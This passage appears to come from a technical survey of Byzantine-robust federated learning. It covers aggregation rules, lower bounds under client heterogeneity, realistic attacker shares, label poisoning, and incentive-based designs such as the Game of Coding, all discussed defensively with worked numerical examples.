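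Someone also has to do the scoring. An earlier design on Bittensor, the blockchain network that Gauntlet runs on, let participants rate one another, and *PoGO* (2025) notes that dishonest participants could coordinate to manipulate those ratings. Gauntlet instead uses validators who put up tokens they can lose for misconduct. In the 2025 version, the validator with the most tokens at stake supplied the list of the top 15, so the selection depended on that validator's honesty.

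*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) applies more of its controls when machines join. The system trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards. The machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Its Authorizer verifies that each newcomer is running the right software, limits how quickly newcomers enter, and assigns them to the parts of the model that need more capacity. Contributors must also have a fast enough connection. They can work only on the middle layers, while the operator runs the first and last parts of the model.

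Once a machine is admitted, the published procedure averages its values with those of the other machines, weighted by the number of examples each processed. It drops machines that respond too slowly but does not compare the values they send. An attacker that passed the software check and then sent false values could do serious damage unless some other safeguard caught it. Gauntlet's loss test would not be simple to add, because each contributor holds only one of the model's seven stages and testing its work would require running the other six.

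## Limits set by numbers and by differences between honest clients

Admission checks, payments and records of past behaviour help keep hostile clients in the minority. If half or more of the clients may be hostile, no selection rule can guarantee a good result without trusted data. If fewer than half may be hostile, guarantees are possible, but they weaken as the honest clients' data differ more from one another.

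### Why half is the limit

Suppose ten clients are training a model with one parameter, and up to five may be hostile. Five send 0 and five send 1. The correct average is 0 if the first five are the honest ones, and 1 if the second five are. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so it has to give the same answer, which is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. If the second group sends a million instead of 1, the error in one of the cases is at least half a million. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because the server would choose each answer with the same probability in both cases.

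With six hostile clients, four of them can mirror the four honest ones in the same way. Tracking clients over many rounds doesn't reveal which group is honest, since the hostile group can follow the training procedure on false data and look just as consistent. The server can tell the groups apart if it has trusted reference data to test each group against.

Honest clients need a majority of whatever the aggregation rule counts, whether that is clients or training images. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tests eight aggregation rules on three medical datasets, each divided among four or six real hospitals or regions. In one dataset, made up of skin images from six centres, a single centre holds 53.4% of the training images. If the server weights clients by their number of images, the weighted median always equals that centre's update, so that one client could control the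 model if it were hostile.

An attack by that centre lowered accuracy by 16 to 25 percentage points under the rules that depend on these weights, but by only 2 to 4 points under rules that count each client once. Under the latter, losing the centre's honest data did more harm than the attack. Malkani trained without the centre and found that this loss lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 points.

Some rules need more than a bare majority of honest clients. Krum's original guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 clients, so it doesn't cover a network of four hospitals with even one attacker. Bulyan requires 4f + 3, or seven clients for one attacker. The datasets in FLamby, the medical benchmark that Malkani used, have between two and six institutions each, so Bulyan's guarantee covers none of them.

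### The smallest possible robustness coefficient

Even when fewer than half the clients are hostile, the robustness coefficient κ, which ties a rule's error to the honest spread, cannot be below f/(n − 2f). The proof by Allouah and colleagues in *Fixing by Mixing* again uses a set of updates that has two explanations. Suppose n − f clients send 0 and f clients send 1:

1. The clients sending 0 may be the honest ones. Their spread is zero, so the definition allows no error and the rule must return 0.
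2. The f clients sending 1 may instead be honest, along with n − 2f of the clients sending 0. The honest average is then f/(n − f), and the honest variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)².
3. The updates are the same, so the rule still returns 0. Its squared error is f²/(n − f)², and dividing this by the variance gives f/(n − 2f).

The table gives this minimum for 100 clients, with SMEA's guarantee for comparison. The third column takes the square root of the minimum to give the error in standard deviations of the honest updates.

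| Hostile clients | Smallest possible κ | Error in standard deviations | κ guaranteed by SMEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 5.3 |
| 40 | 2 | 1.4 | 24 |
| 45 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 99 |

With 45 hostile clients, any rule's result can be more than two standard deviations from the honest clients' average. SMEA's guarantee also loosens, from 4.5 times the minimum with ten hostile clients to 22 times with 45.

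A server might respond by assuming a large number of attackers to be safe, but this can also make the result less accurate. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) extends the proof to a rule set to tolerate f̂ hostile clients when only f are present. Its calculation implies that κ is at least f̂/(n − f − f̂). For a rule set to tolerate 30 hostile clients out of 100, the minimum is 0.75 if 30 are hostile, 0.5 if ten are, and 0.43 if none are. In that last case, 70 honest clients might send 0 and the other 30 might send 1. The correct average is 0.3, but the rule has to return 0 in case the 30 are attackers.

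### When an honest client looks like an attacker

Even one attacker among 100 clients can cause a large error if there is no limit on how much the honest clients differ. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) gives an example in which 98 clients send 0, one sends −990 and one sends 990, and one of the last two is hostile. The honest average is −10 if the client sending −990 is honest, and 10 if the client sending 990 is. The server can't tell which, so its answer is off by at least 10 in one of the two cases, and more extreme values would increase the error. The argument still holds if every client sends a complete description of its data distribution, because the attacker can send what an honest client with unusual data would send.

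Every guarantee therefore assumes some limit on heterogeneity. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) let ζ² bound the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient. They prove that, for any algorithm, there are honest losses for which the final model's squared gradient is at least of the order of εζ² and the loss exceeds its minimum by at least the order of εζ²/μ, where μ is again the loss's curvature. An update that is far from the rest may be an attack or may come from a client with rare and valuable data, so the server can err either by using it or by ignoring it.

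This error is a floor that further training cannot lower. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) separates it from the optimisation error, which shrinks with more computation. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, prove that momentum removes the part of the floor caused by noisy gradients but not the part caused by heterogeneity. Larger local datasets don't necessarily help either. In the paper that introduced SMEA, Allouah and colleagues give a lower bound for training with privacy protection. The terms due to privacy shrink with the square of the number of examples per client, while the heterogeneity term, (f/n)·G², does not depend on that number. (G² is another name for the bound ζ².)

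A fixed bound on heterogeneity is often unrealistic. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example of two honest clients with a least-squares loss. One client's gradient equals the model's parameter θ and the other's is always 0, so their disagreement grows without limit as θ does. The paper therefore allows the variance of the honest gradients to be as large as

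G² + B² · ‖average honest gradient‖²

where B measures how fast disagreement grows with the gradient. It proves that an algorithm can guarantee a bounded error only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

The limit is 1/2 at B = 0, 1/3 at B = 1, 1/6 at B = 2 and 1/11 at B = 3. Even below the limit, the worst-case loss exceeds its minimum by at least G²/(8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f).

The proof shows how a small hostile minority can be enough. Suppose 80 of 100 clients are honest and have losses that hardly depend on the model. Ten others have steep losses with their minimum at 0, and the last ten have equally steep losses with their minimum at a distant point. One of these two groups of ten is hostile. The 80 clients have little effect on which model is best, so the server in effect faces a tie between ten honest clients and ten hostile ones.

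With ten hostile clients out of 100, the factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) is 0.125 at B = 0 and 0.25 at B = 2, and it grows without limit as B² approaches 8. For a rule with a given κ, Ruan and colleagues derive a floor of order κG²/(1 − κB²). Substituting the smallest possible κ gives the same factor. With SMEA's guaranteed κ of 0.56, however, the bound is finite only if B² is below about 1.8. Applying these results requires an estimate of B, and *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives a way to bound it using the similarity in curvature between the clients' losses.

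The floor disappears if G is zero, which happens when a single model minimises every honest client's loss. A network large enough to fit all the honest clients' data comes close to this. The honest gradients then all shrink towards zero, so harmful updates stand out late in training. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the optimum when G is zero if B² is below 1/(60cε), where c is a constant that depends on the rule. If c is 1 and 10% of the clients are hostile, B² has to be below 0.17, so the theorem covers only mild differences between honest clients. A larger network also doesn't help where honest clients give different labels to the same image, because no model can match all of those labels.

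### What "minimax optimal" means

Researchers call some of these algorithms minimax optimal in the statistical sense, which means that no other algorithm has a better worst-case error rate, usually ignoring constant factors. The worst case is over all attacks and all honest losses that satisfy the stated assumptions, so changing the assumptions can change which algorithm is optimal. The server doesn't have to solve a game during training.

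*Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives* (Murata, Niwa and colleagues, 2024) replaces the limit on the average difference between clients with a limit on the largest difference. Every honest client's gradient must be within a distance ζmax of the average of the honest clients' gradients. The paper's method, Momentum Screening, keeps a client's momentum if at least half of all the clients' momentums are within a radius τ of it, then averages the momentums it keeps.

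If τ is at least the largest distance between two honest momentums, every honest client passes. A hostile client can pass only if at least one honest client is within τ of it, because fewer than half the clients are hostile. A hostile client that passes is therefore within 2τ of every honest client. At most a fraction ε of the clients that pass are hostile, so they can move the average by at most 2ετ.

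The squared error is therefore at most 4ε²τ² in one round. Murata and colleagues show that the floor over a whole training run is of order ε²ζmax², and they prove that no algorithm can do better under the same assumption. This is consistent with the floor of εζ² because that floor covers a wider range of honest losses.

Which guarantee is better depends on the kind of heterogeneity. Suppose there are 100 clients, ten of them hostile, and the honest clients have one-parameter gradients:

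| Honest gradients | ε × average squared difference | ε² × largest squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 45 clients at −1 and 45 at 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 89 clients at 0 and one at 90 | 8.9 | 79 |

Momentum Screening has the better guarantee when honest clients all differ from the rest by about the same amount, but a much worse one when a single honest client is far from the others. Murata and colleagues found that the largest difference among honest clients was roughly one to three times the average on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a more realistic federated dataset. At a ratio of 3, Momentum Screening has the better rate if less than about 11% of the clients are hostile.

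Murata and colleagues tested Momentum Screening with 20 clients, three of them hostile, and reported the lowest accuracy across five attacks. For the larger of two networks on CIFAR-10, this was 82.8% with Momentum Screening and 22.7% with centred clipping. But the honest clients all had similar mixtures of even and uneven data, so the test didn't include a single unusual client, a case the method handles badly. Momentum Screening doesn't require f, but the server still has to choose τ, and they set its final value separately for each model and dataset.

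### Mixing updates before selection

Differences between clients can make a robust rule fail even when nobody attacks. If six clients send 1 and five send −1, the average is 0.09, but the median is 1 and Krum must choose either 1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server randomly divides the updates into groups of s, averages each group and applies its usual rule to the averages. The variance between honest groups falls by a factor of s, but one hostile client contaminates its whole group, so the hostile share can grow by the same factor.

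Karimireddy and colleagues tested groups of two on MNIST, with each client holding examples of only some digits. In the runs without attackers, some digits were much rarer than others. In the other runs, five of 25 clients carried out a "mimic" attack, in which they all copied one honest client. The server can't identify the attackers by their updates, because an honest client sent the same update. The table gives accuracy.

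| Rule | No attack | No attack, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

In the runs without attackers, models trained with Krum or either of the two medians learned only the two or three most common digits when bucketing wasn't used. Bucketing recovered much of the lost accuracy, but plain averaging was still at least as good as Krum and the medians in these tests. Averaging is vulnerable to large updates, which the mimic attack doesn't use.

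Random grouping can also produce bad groups. *Fixing by Mixing* avoids this with nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. In the five-client example used for SMEA, the honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 and the attacker sends 9. For each honest client, the four closest updates are the honest ones, so all four values become 1.05. The attacker's value becomes (9 + 1.3 + 1.1 + 1.0)/4 = 3.1. The median of the mixed values is 1.05, which equals the honest average, whereas the median of the original values is 1.1.

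Mixing changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1). For Krum with 100 clients, this lowers the guaranteed coefficient from 6.1 to 0.57 if one client is hostile. With ten hostile clients, it rises slightly from 6.8 to 6.9, so an improvement is guaranteed only when few clients are hostile.

The experiments were more encouraging. Allouah and colleagues tested 17 clients, four of them hostile, on very uneven MNIST data and recorded each method's lowest accuracy across five attacks. The trimmed mean reached 27% on its own, 43% with bucketing and 79% with nearest neighbour mixing. For the geometric median, bucketing lowered accuracy from 58% to 40%, while mixing raised it to 75%. Bucketing may have done harm here because putting 17 clients into pairs makes nine groups, and four hostile clients can contaminate four of them. Accuracy without an attack was 98%, so mixing still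 left a gap of about 20 points.

Both methods are harder to use in small networks. Bucketing requires more than 2f groups, which is impossible with four clients, and Malkani notes that six clients with one attacker form only three groups. Nearest neighbour mixing works with fewer clients, but the server has to know f and compare every pair of updates.

### Minimising the loss of the worst-off client

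Agnostic federated learning, which Mohri, Sivek and Suresh proposed in 2019, is the fairness method mentioned earlier, whose worst case is over honest clients. It treats the mixture of people who will use the model as unknown, and the server solves

minimise over models θ: max over weights λ of Σᵢ λᵢLᵢ(θ)

where Lᵢ(θ) is the model's loss on client i's data, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. If any such weights are allowed, the maximum puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss. In the earlier game against the worst direction, the server lowered the weights of clients that disagreed with the rest. Here, a client whose data the model fits badly gets more weight.

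Wu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Advocating for the Silent*, have the related aim of making the model work for clients that never take part in training, for instance because their connections are unreliable. Many participants have redundant data, as when several drones photograph the same area, so training on all of it adds little. Examples that are rare among the participants may be common elsewhere, so the paper's measure of risk gives rare examples more weight. It multiplies the loss on an example with probability p by log(1/p), which is 4.6 when p is 1% and 0.7 when p is 50%. One of the paper's selection policies picks the clients least similar to the rest.

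Both approaches favour clients that a trust filter would remove. Suppose a model has one parameter, four honest clients have best values of 0, 0, 0 and 4 for it, and each client's loss is the squared distance from its best value. A hostile fifth client may join and behave as if its best value were −20. The table shows the model that each method produces and the loss of the honest client whose best value is 4. The policy based on dissimilarity picks the two clients with the largest total distance from the others and averages their values. SMEA assumes one attacker.

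| Method | Model, no attack | Loss of client at 4 | Model, with attacker | Loss of client at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1 | 9 | −3.2 | 52 |
| Minimising the highest loss | 2 | 4 | −8 | 144 |
| Picking the two least similar clients | 2 | 4 | −8 | 144 |
| SMEA | 0 | 16 | 1 | 9 |

Without an attacker, minimising the highest loss serves the unusual client best and SMEA serves it worst. When an attacker is present, the order reverses. SMEA serves the unusual client better with an attacker than without one, because it drops the attacker instead of that client.

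In agnostic federated learning, an attacker may not need unusual data if clients report their own losses. If the attacker claims a loss of 1,000, the weights shift towards it and its updates steer the model. The honest clients' losses then rise, but they regain no weight until those losses reach 1,000.

### Which honest clients lose influence

This conflict also arises in Malkani's hospital data, not just in constructed examples. When each hospital counted equally, the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping gave the least influence to the hospital with the most atypical updates. In the heart disease dataset, that was the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 6% of the training data. In the cancer and skin datasets, larger institutions tended to have less influence, with correlations between size and influence of −0.35 to −0.77 for the median-type rules and centred clipping.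 Protecting small hospitals would therefore not be enough to protect unusual ones.

Weighting hospitals by size doesn't solve the problem, because the largest one can then dominate, as in the skin dataset. A hospital with less influence also won't necessarily get worse predictions for its own patients, since its data may still resemble those of other hospitals. But Malkani cites work by Touat and Bouchenak in which robust rules treated demographic groups unequally, and in Karimireddy and colleagues' test without attackers, the model failed to learn the rare digits.

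The usual compromise is to limit every client's influence without removing anyone. In the example with best values of 0, 0, 0 and 4, suppose the server uses centred clipping, starts from 0 and treats any value more than 4 away as exactly 4 away. Without an attacker it returns 1, the honest average. With the attacker at −20, which is clipped to −4, it returns 0. The unusual client's loss is 9 without the attacker and 16 with it, both below the 144 above. But the server has to know roughly how far an honest client can be from the rest. If the limit were 1, the result without an attacker would be 0.25, and the unusual client would have little influence.

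Clients can also have personal models. *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) has each client train its own model alongside the shared one, with a penalty for moving away from the shared model. If the client at 4 minimises (v − 4)² + (v − θ)², its personal model v is halfway between 4 and the shared model θ. With SMEA's shared model of 0, its loss falls from 16 to 4. Even with a shared model of −8, its loss falls from 144 to 36. This assumes that the client has enough data to train a useful model of its own, so it does not help the clients Wu and colleagues are concerned about, which receive only the shared model.

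Wang, Yi and colleagues' 2025 distributionally robust method also combines the two aims, preparing for unfamiliar data while reducing the effect of outliers, but those outliers are bad examples within clients' datasets, not hostile clients. Against Byzantine clients, any method that protects an honest minority must assume a limit on how unusual that minority can be. Without that limit, a server in the example that moves the model to 2 to accommodate an honest client at 4 would have to move it to 200 for one at 400, and an attacker can claim to be that client.

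## When planning for the worst case is justified

Guarding against the worst attack makes some training runs worse. SMEA drops honest updates even when nobody attacks, and the median can ignore clients with rare data. The server's operator needs a reason to accept these losses, and the minimax criterion is only one way to decide whether the protection is worth it.

### Three criteria for one choice

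Suppose a server can use either plain averaging or a selection rule. With averaging, the finished model errs on 5% of inputs if nobody attacks and on 90% if someone does. With selection, it errs on 9% and 20%. Decision theory offers three common ways to choose:

- The server can compare the largest loss that each option allows. Abraham Wald built a general theory of statistical decisions around this minimax criterion in the 1940s.
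- It can compare the largest regret, as Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Regret is the difference between an option's loss and the lowest loss available in the same circumstances.
- It can compare expected losses, which requires a probability of attack.

| | Error, no attack | Error, attack | Worst loss | Worst regret | Expected error, 2% chance of attack | Expected error, 10% chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
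| Plain averaging | 5% | 90% | 90% | 70 points | 6.7% | 13.5% |
| Selection | 9% | 20% | 20% | 4 points | 9.2% | 10.1% |

Both worst-case criteria favour selection here, but they can disagree. If an attack on averaging raised the error only to 22%, selection would still have the smaller worst loss, 20% against 22%. But its worst regret would be 4 points, against 2 for averaging, so Savage's criterion would favour averaging.

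If an attack has probability p, the expected error is 5 + 85p for averaging and 9 + 11p for selection. The two are equal when 74p = 4, which gives p ≈ 5.4%, or about one in 18. Above that, selection has the lower expected error. The server therefore only has to judge whether p is above or below this threshold, and doesn't need a precise estimate.

This threshold rises with the error that selection adds when there is no attack. If selection erred on 6% of inputs without an attack instead of 9%, the threshold would be 1.4%, and if it erred on 15%, the threshold would be 12.5%. Selection tends to add the most error when honest clients have very different data.

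It also matters whether anyone would notice the damage. Few operators would release a model that is wrong 90% of the time. If the operator discards the model and trains again, and the wasted run is as bad as 20 extra points of error, the threshold rises to 44%. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model still works on ordinary inputs.

### Whether an attacker makes the worst case likely

The main objection to minimax is that it ignores how likely each outcome is. In this example, it favours selection even if the chance of an attack is one in a million, although selection would then add 4 points of error in practically every run.

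The usual reply is that an attacker, unlike the weather, responds to the server's choice. Suppose an attack is worthwhile to the attacker only if it adds more than 20 points of error. It would add 85 points if the server uses averaging but only 11 if it uses selection, so the attacker attacks only under averaging. If a capable attacker exists with probability a, the expected error is 5 + 85a with averaging and 9 with selection. The threshold above which selection has the lower expected error falls slightly, to a = 4.7%, because selection also deters the attack.

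The reply is right about which attack to expect, since an attacker that knows the rule will adapt to it, but it doesn't show that there is an attacker. If a is 1%, averaging still has the lower expected error, 5.85% against 9%. A reasonable compromise is to assume the worst attack but assign an ordinary probability to there being an attacker. The defence that Li and colleagues trained against simulated attackers comes close to this.

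### How many clients an attacker can realistically control

Research on robust rules often assumes that 20% or more of the clients are hostile. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that this is implausible for a service such as Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations. An attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach 25%. Based on surveys and discussions with practitioners, they estimate that an attacker could realistically corrupt the data of at most about 0.1% of clients, or break into at most about 0.01% of devices and alter their updates directly.

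Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's price of about $25 for a cheap phone. The attacker would also have to bypass the phones' security, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the training software. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that people with those skills could make money more directly, for instance by stealing passwords. An insider at the company might reach a much larger share of devices, but would probably also control the server, in which case no selection rule would help.

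They tested these smaller attacks on plain averaging, with 25 to 50 clients in each round. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of clients poisoned their data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% sent manipulated updates. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, the same two attacks lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 85.3% and 76.4%, respectively. For FEMNIST, the paper's introduction gives a loss of 10 points from manipulated updates, but its results section gives about 2.

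Random sampling explains much of this. If 0.01% of clients are hostile and the server draws 50 in each round, a hostile client takes part about once in 200 rounds. However, one enormous update is enough to ruin a plain average. Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model could score well and still be useless later. To get the reported accuracy, a server would have to save earlier versions of the model and reliably identify the best one.

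The server can limit the length of updates by scaling down any that exceed a fixed threshold, then averaging as usual. With up to 1% of clients hostile, this limit kept the loss of accuracy below 1 point in most settings, much like Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients hostile, accuracy fell by somewhat less than 5 points with the limit and did not fall with the other two rules.

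The same paper gives the price of several rules when nobody attacks. On unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, accuracy was as follows:

| Rule | Accuracy without an attack | Price of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.6% | none |
| Length limit | 86.6% | 0 points |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | 0 points |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | 0.4 points |
| Median | 84.2% | 2.4 points |
| Bulyan | 81.1% | 5.5 points |
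| Krum | 46.9% | 39.7 points |

The length limit is worth using however unlikely an attack is, because it has no drawback, so justifying it doesn't require assuming the worst case. It also takes about as much computation as averaging. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, which takes a lot of computation in rounds with thousands of clients. On these figures, Krum would be hard to justify even if an attack were quite likely.

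These conclusions apply to large services that control who can register. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already prevents anyone from creating many fake clients. Operators of open networks can't assume this, and some of these networks, like the one that trained Covenant-72B, have few participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues also argue that contracts and professional security make manipulated updates unlikely in groups of banks or hospitals. This is a judgement about incentives rather than an experimental result, and it may not hold if the model is valuable or a member is careless.

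The paper also leaves out backdoors. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later tested six backdoor attacks on plain averaging under similar restrictions, using images, text and tabular data. They used 100 clients, of which 1% to 10% were hostile, and drew ten at random in each round. The attackers could not enlarge their updates or see honest clients' updates. To avoid counting brief successes, Chen and colleagues averaged the attack success rate over the last tenth of training.

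Under realistic restrictions, attacks that had worked almost everywhere in idealised tests became much less reliable. On the tabular dataset Texas100, one attack remained effective, but three others did much worse. On Purchase100, another attack succeeded at one share of hostile clients, but accuracy on ordinary data collapsed at that share, so an operator would probably have noticed. On CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, several attacks still had high success rates. The restrictions therefore lower the estimated probability of a successful backdoor without making it negligible. The paper doesn't report results for attacks that aim to make the model inaccurate.

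Chen and colleagues also underestimate how likely an attack is to persist in one of their examples. They calculate that if each client has a 10% chance of selection, an attack has only a 0.001% chance of lasting five rounds in a row. This is right for one particular client, but if ten of 100 clients are hostile, at least one takes part in 67% of rounds, and the chance of five such rounds in a row is about 13%.

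Most operators seem to have sided with the sceptics, or at least not acted on the warnings. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, only three offer Krum or Bulyan, while all nine from industry support plain averaging. This low adoption may reflect a low risk of attack, but cost or complexity may also explain it.

### When attackers can only corrupt their data

A threat model includes both the number of attackers and what they can send. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that plain averaging can have a better guarantee than rules designed for arbitrary attacks when the attack is data poisoning in which some clients have false labels. One such client would be an office worker who marks spam as legitimate to spoil a shared filter.

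Suppose a model has one parameter and a loss function that keeps every gradient between 0 and 3. Of nine honest clients, six send 0 and three send 3, so the correct average is 1. A tenth client is hostile, and the trimmed mean and SMEA are configured for one attacker. The table shows what each rule returns.

| Rule | Poisoning client sends 0 | Poisoning client sends 3 | Byzantine client sends −90 |
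|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.90 | 1.20 | −8.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| SMEA | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against the poisoning client, averaging is never off by more than 0.20, while each of the other rules is off by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases. Discarding honest clients at 3 causes more error than keeping the poisoner in the average. Against the Byzantine client, averaging is by far the worst rule.

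Let δ be the share of poisoned clients, and let A be the largest distance between a poisoned gradient and the honest average. The plain average differs from the honest one by δ times the difference between the poisoned and honest averages, so its error is at most δA. A robust rule's error is at most ρξ, where ξ is the largest distance between an honest gradient and the honest average. The factor ρ depends on the rule, but Peng and colleagues prove that it is at least δ/(1 − 2δ) when δ is at most a third, and at least 1 when δ is larger.

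Comparing the two bounds gives a simple condition. For δ up to a third, averaging has a better guarantee than even the best possible robust rule if

A < ξ/(1 − 2δ)

A can be up to 1.25 times ξ with 10% of clients poisoned, and up to 2.5 times ξ with 30%. In the example, A and ξ are both 2, so the bounds are 0.20 for averaging and 0.25 for the best robust rule.

False labels can't produce arbitrarily large gradients in common classification models. For softmax regression, a simple classifier, Peng and colleagues show that the size of the inputs limits A. When each honest client has examples of only one class, ξ is of the same order as A, so the condition is plausible. The error that remains with averaging over a whole training run is then within a constant factor of the smallest that any rule could guarantee without knowing who is hostile. This assumes that attackers change only the labels.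 A client that also altered its inputs could produce larger gradients unless the software restricted the range of the inputs.

The experiments had ten clients, one of them poisoned. When each client held a single class, averaging gave the highest accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Every rule still did worse than averaging did with no attack, which was partly unavoidable because the poisoned client held all the examples of one class. When the data were evenly spread, averaging did clearly worse than the robust rules for softmax regression, but most methods did about equally well for neural networks. With moderately uneven data, two of the robust methods were usually among the best. Averaging is therefore a good choice when clients' data differ greatly and clients can only mislabel data, but it is not a general defence against poisoning.

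To compare how much poisoning and Byzantine clients harm performance on new data, Boudou and colleagues construct a case in which the effect of one training example on the model is exactly proportional to the generalisation error. With SMEA and at least a third of the clients hostile, the best Byzantine attack there causes more generalisation error than any data poisoning, by a factor of the order of

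(n − f)/√(f(n − 2f))

This expression is 2.0 for 15 clients with five hostile, 3.0 for 15 clients with seven hostile, and 5.2 for 100 clients with 49 hostile. In a numerical test with 15 clients, the Byzantine attack also did substantially more harm when fewer than a third were hostile. No proof yet shows whether the gap in that range is a constant factor or grows with the number of clients.

The operator could therefore make the stronger attack impossible instead of tolerating it. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a client prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The client would commit to a dataset at the start and then prove that each update came from it. A Byzantine client could then attack only by poisoning its data, so the server would still need a rule that tolerates poisoned data.

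However, producing these proofs can take more work than the computation itself. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) puts the usual limit for a single server at about 100 million gates, the elementary steps of the calculation, which is far too few for modern models.

### Participants who want to be paid

Many participants do not want to damage the model. To save electricity, a paid client may train on fewer examples than it claims. It may also add more privacy noise than the server would like. Its payoff is its payment minus its costs. A designer who models this as a zero-sum game would expect the most harmful update possible and miss the obvious remedy, which is to change the payments.

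In *CoSIFL*, Xie, Zhang and Yin (2025) model payments as a leader–follower game. The server sets the total reward, the participants and the number of rounds. Each client then decides how much data to use, how much noise to add and when to raise an alarm that the shared model may have been poisoned. Clients base their alarms on how the shared model compares with their own on a private test set. The rewards depend on the data clients contribute and the reliability of their alarms. Xie and colleagues prove that the game has a unique equilibrium.

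The rewards follow a Tullock contest, in which each client's share of the prize equals its share of the total contribution. Suppose two clients compete for a reward of 100, and each training example a client uses costs it 1. At equilibrium, each client uses 25 examples, receives 50 and keeps 25 after costs. If the server doubles the reward, each uses 50 examples. A malicious client might not respond to the money, so Xie and colleagues combine the payments with robust aggregation.

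An attacker may also want to be paid. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2024) uses this incentive to get results without an honest majority. In its setting, a server gives the same computation to two machines, one honest and one hostile, and doesn't know which is which. The honest answer differs from the true value by at most Δ because of rounding or approximation. If the two answers are within ηΔ of each other, the server accepts them and returns the midpoint. Otherwise it rejects both and has no result.

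An attacker that only wanted to stop the computation could send an answer far from the honest one every time, and the server could not prevent it. But an attacker that wants to be paid or to influence the result needs the server to accept its answer, so it has to stay fairly close to the honest one. The server announces η first, typically in a public program on a blockchain, and the attacker responds.

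Suppose Δ is 1, and the honest error is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Two honest answers are never more than 2 apart, so η = 2 seems a natural choice. In an example from the 2026 tutorial, the attacker's payoff is the logarithm of the mean squared error plus three-quarters of the logarithm of the chance of acceptance. The attacker sends an answer a fixed distance from the truth, above or below it with equal probability:

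| Attacker's distance from the truth | Chance of acceptance | Mean squared error if accepted | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| 2.00 | 50% | 1.58 | −0.06 |
| 2.26 | 37% | 2.10 | 0.00 |
| 2.60 | 20% | 2.89 | −0.14 |

The attacker does best when the mean squared error is about 2.26, so the server gets a result only 37% of the time. If the server's payoff is 25 times the chance of acceptance minus the mean squared error, a looser limit raises that payoff from about 7 to about 10. At the equilibrium, η is 6.75, the server accepts 81% of the time and the mean squared error is 10.07.

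The looser limit leads to a typical error of 3.2, more than three times the largest honest error. It makes sense only because this server's payoff gives so much weight to having an answer. In another of the tutorial's examples, where the attacker cares less about acceptance and the server has a different payoff, the chance of acceptance at equilibrium is only 21%.

Adding hostile machines doesn't help the attacker in this game. *Game of Coding* (2024), a follow-up on fake identities, examines this for the case of a single honest machine. The server uses only the highest and lowest answers, so an extra hostile answer between them changes nothing, and one outside them makes rejection more likely. The equilibrium therefore depends on the number of honest machines but not on the number of hostile ones. However, the attacker's payoff in this model depends only on the error and the chance of acceptance.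 If the system paid every accepted machine separately, registering more machines could still be profitable.

The honest machines in this setting all carry out the same computation, so they disagree only slightly, whereas clients in federated learning have private data, so even honest ones send different updates. The method therefore suits a server that can give the same batch of data to several machines and accept the repeated work. *Game of Coding* initially considered results that are a single number, and *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) extends the approach to results such as gradients. *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (2026) considers attackers whose errors depend on the computation, which the original model assumes they don't.

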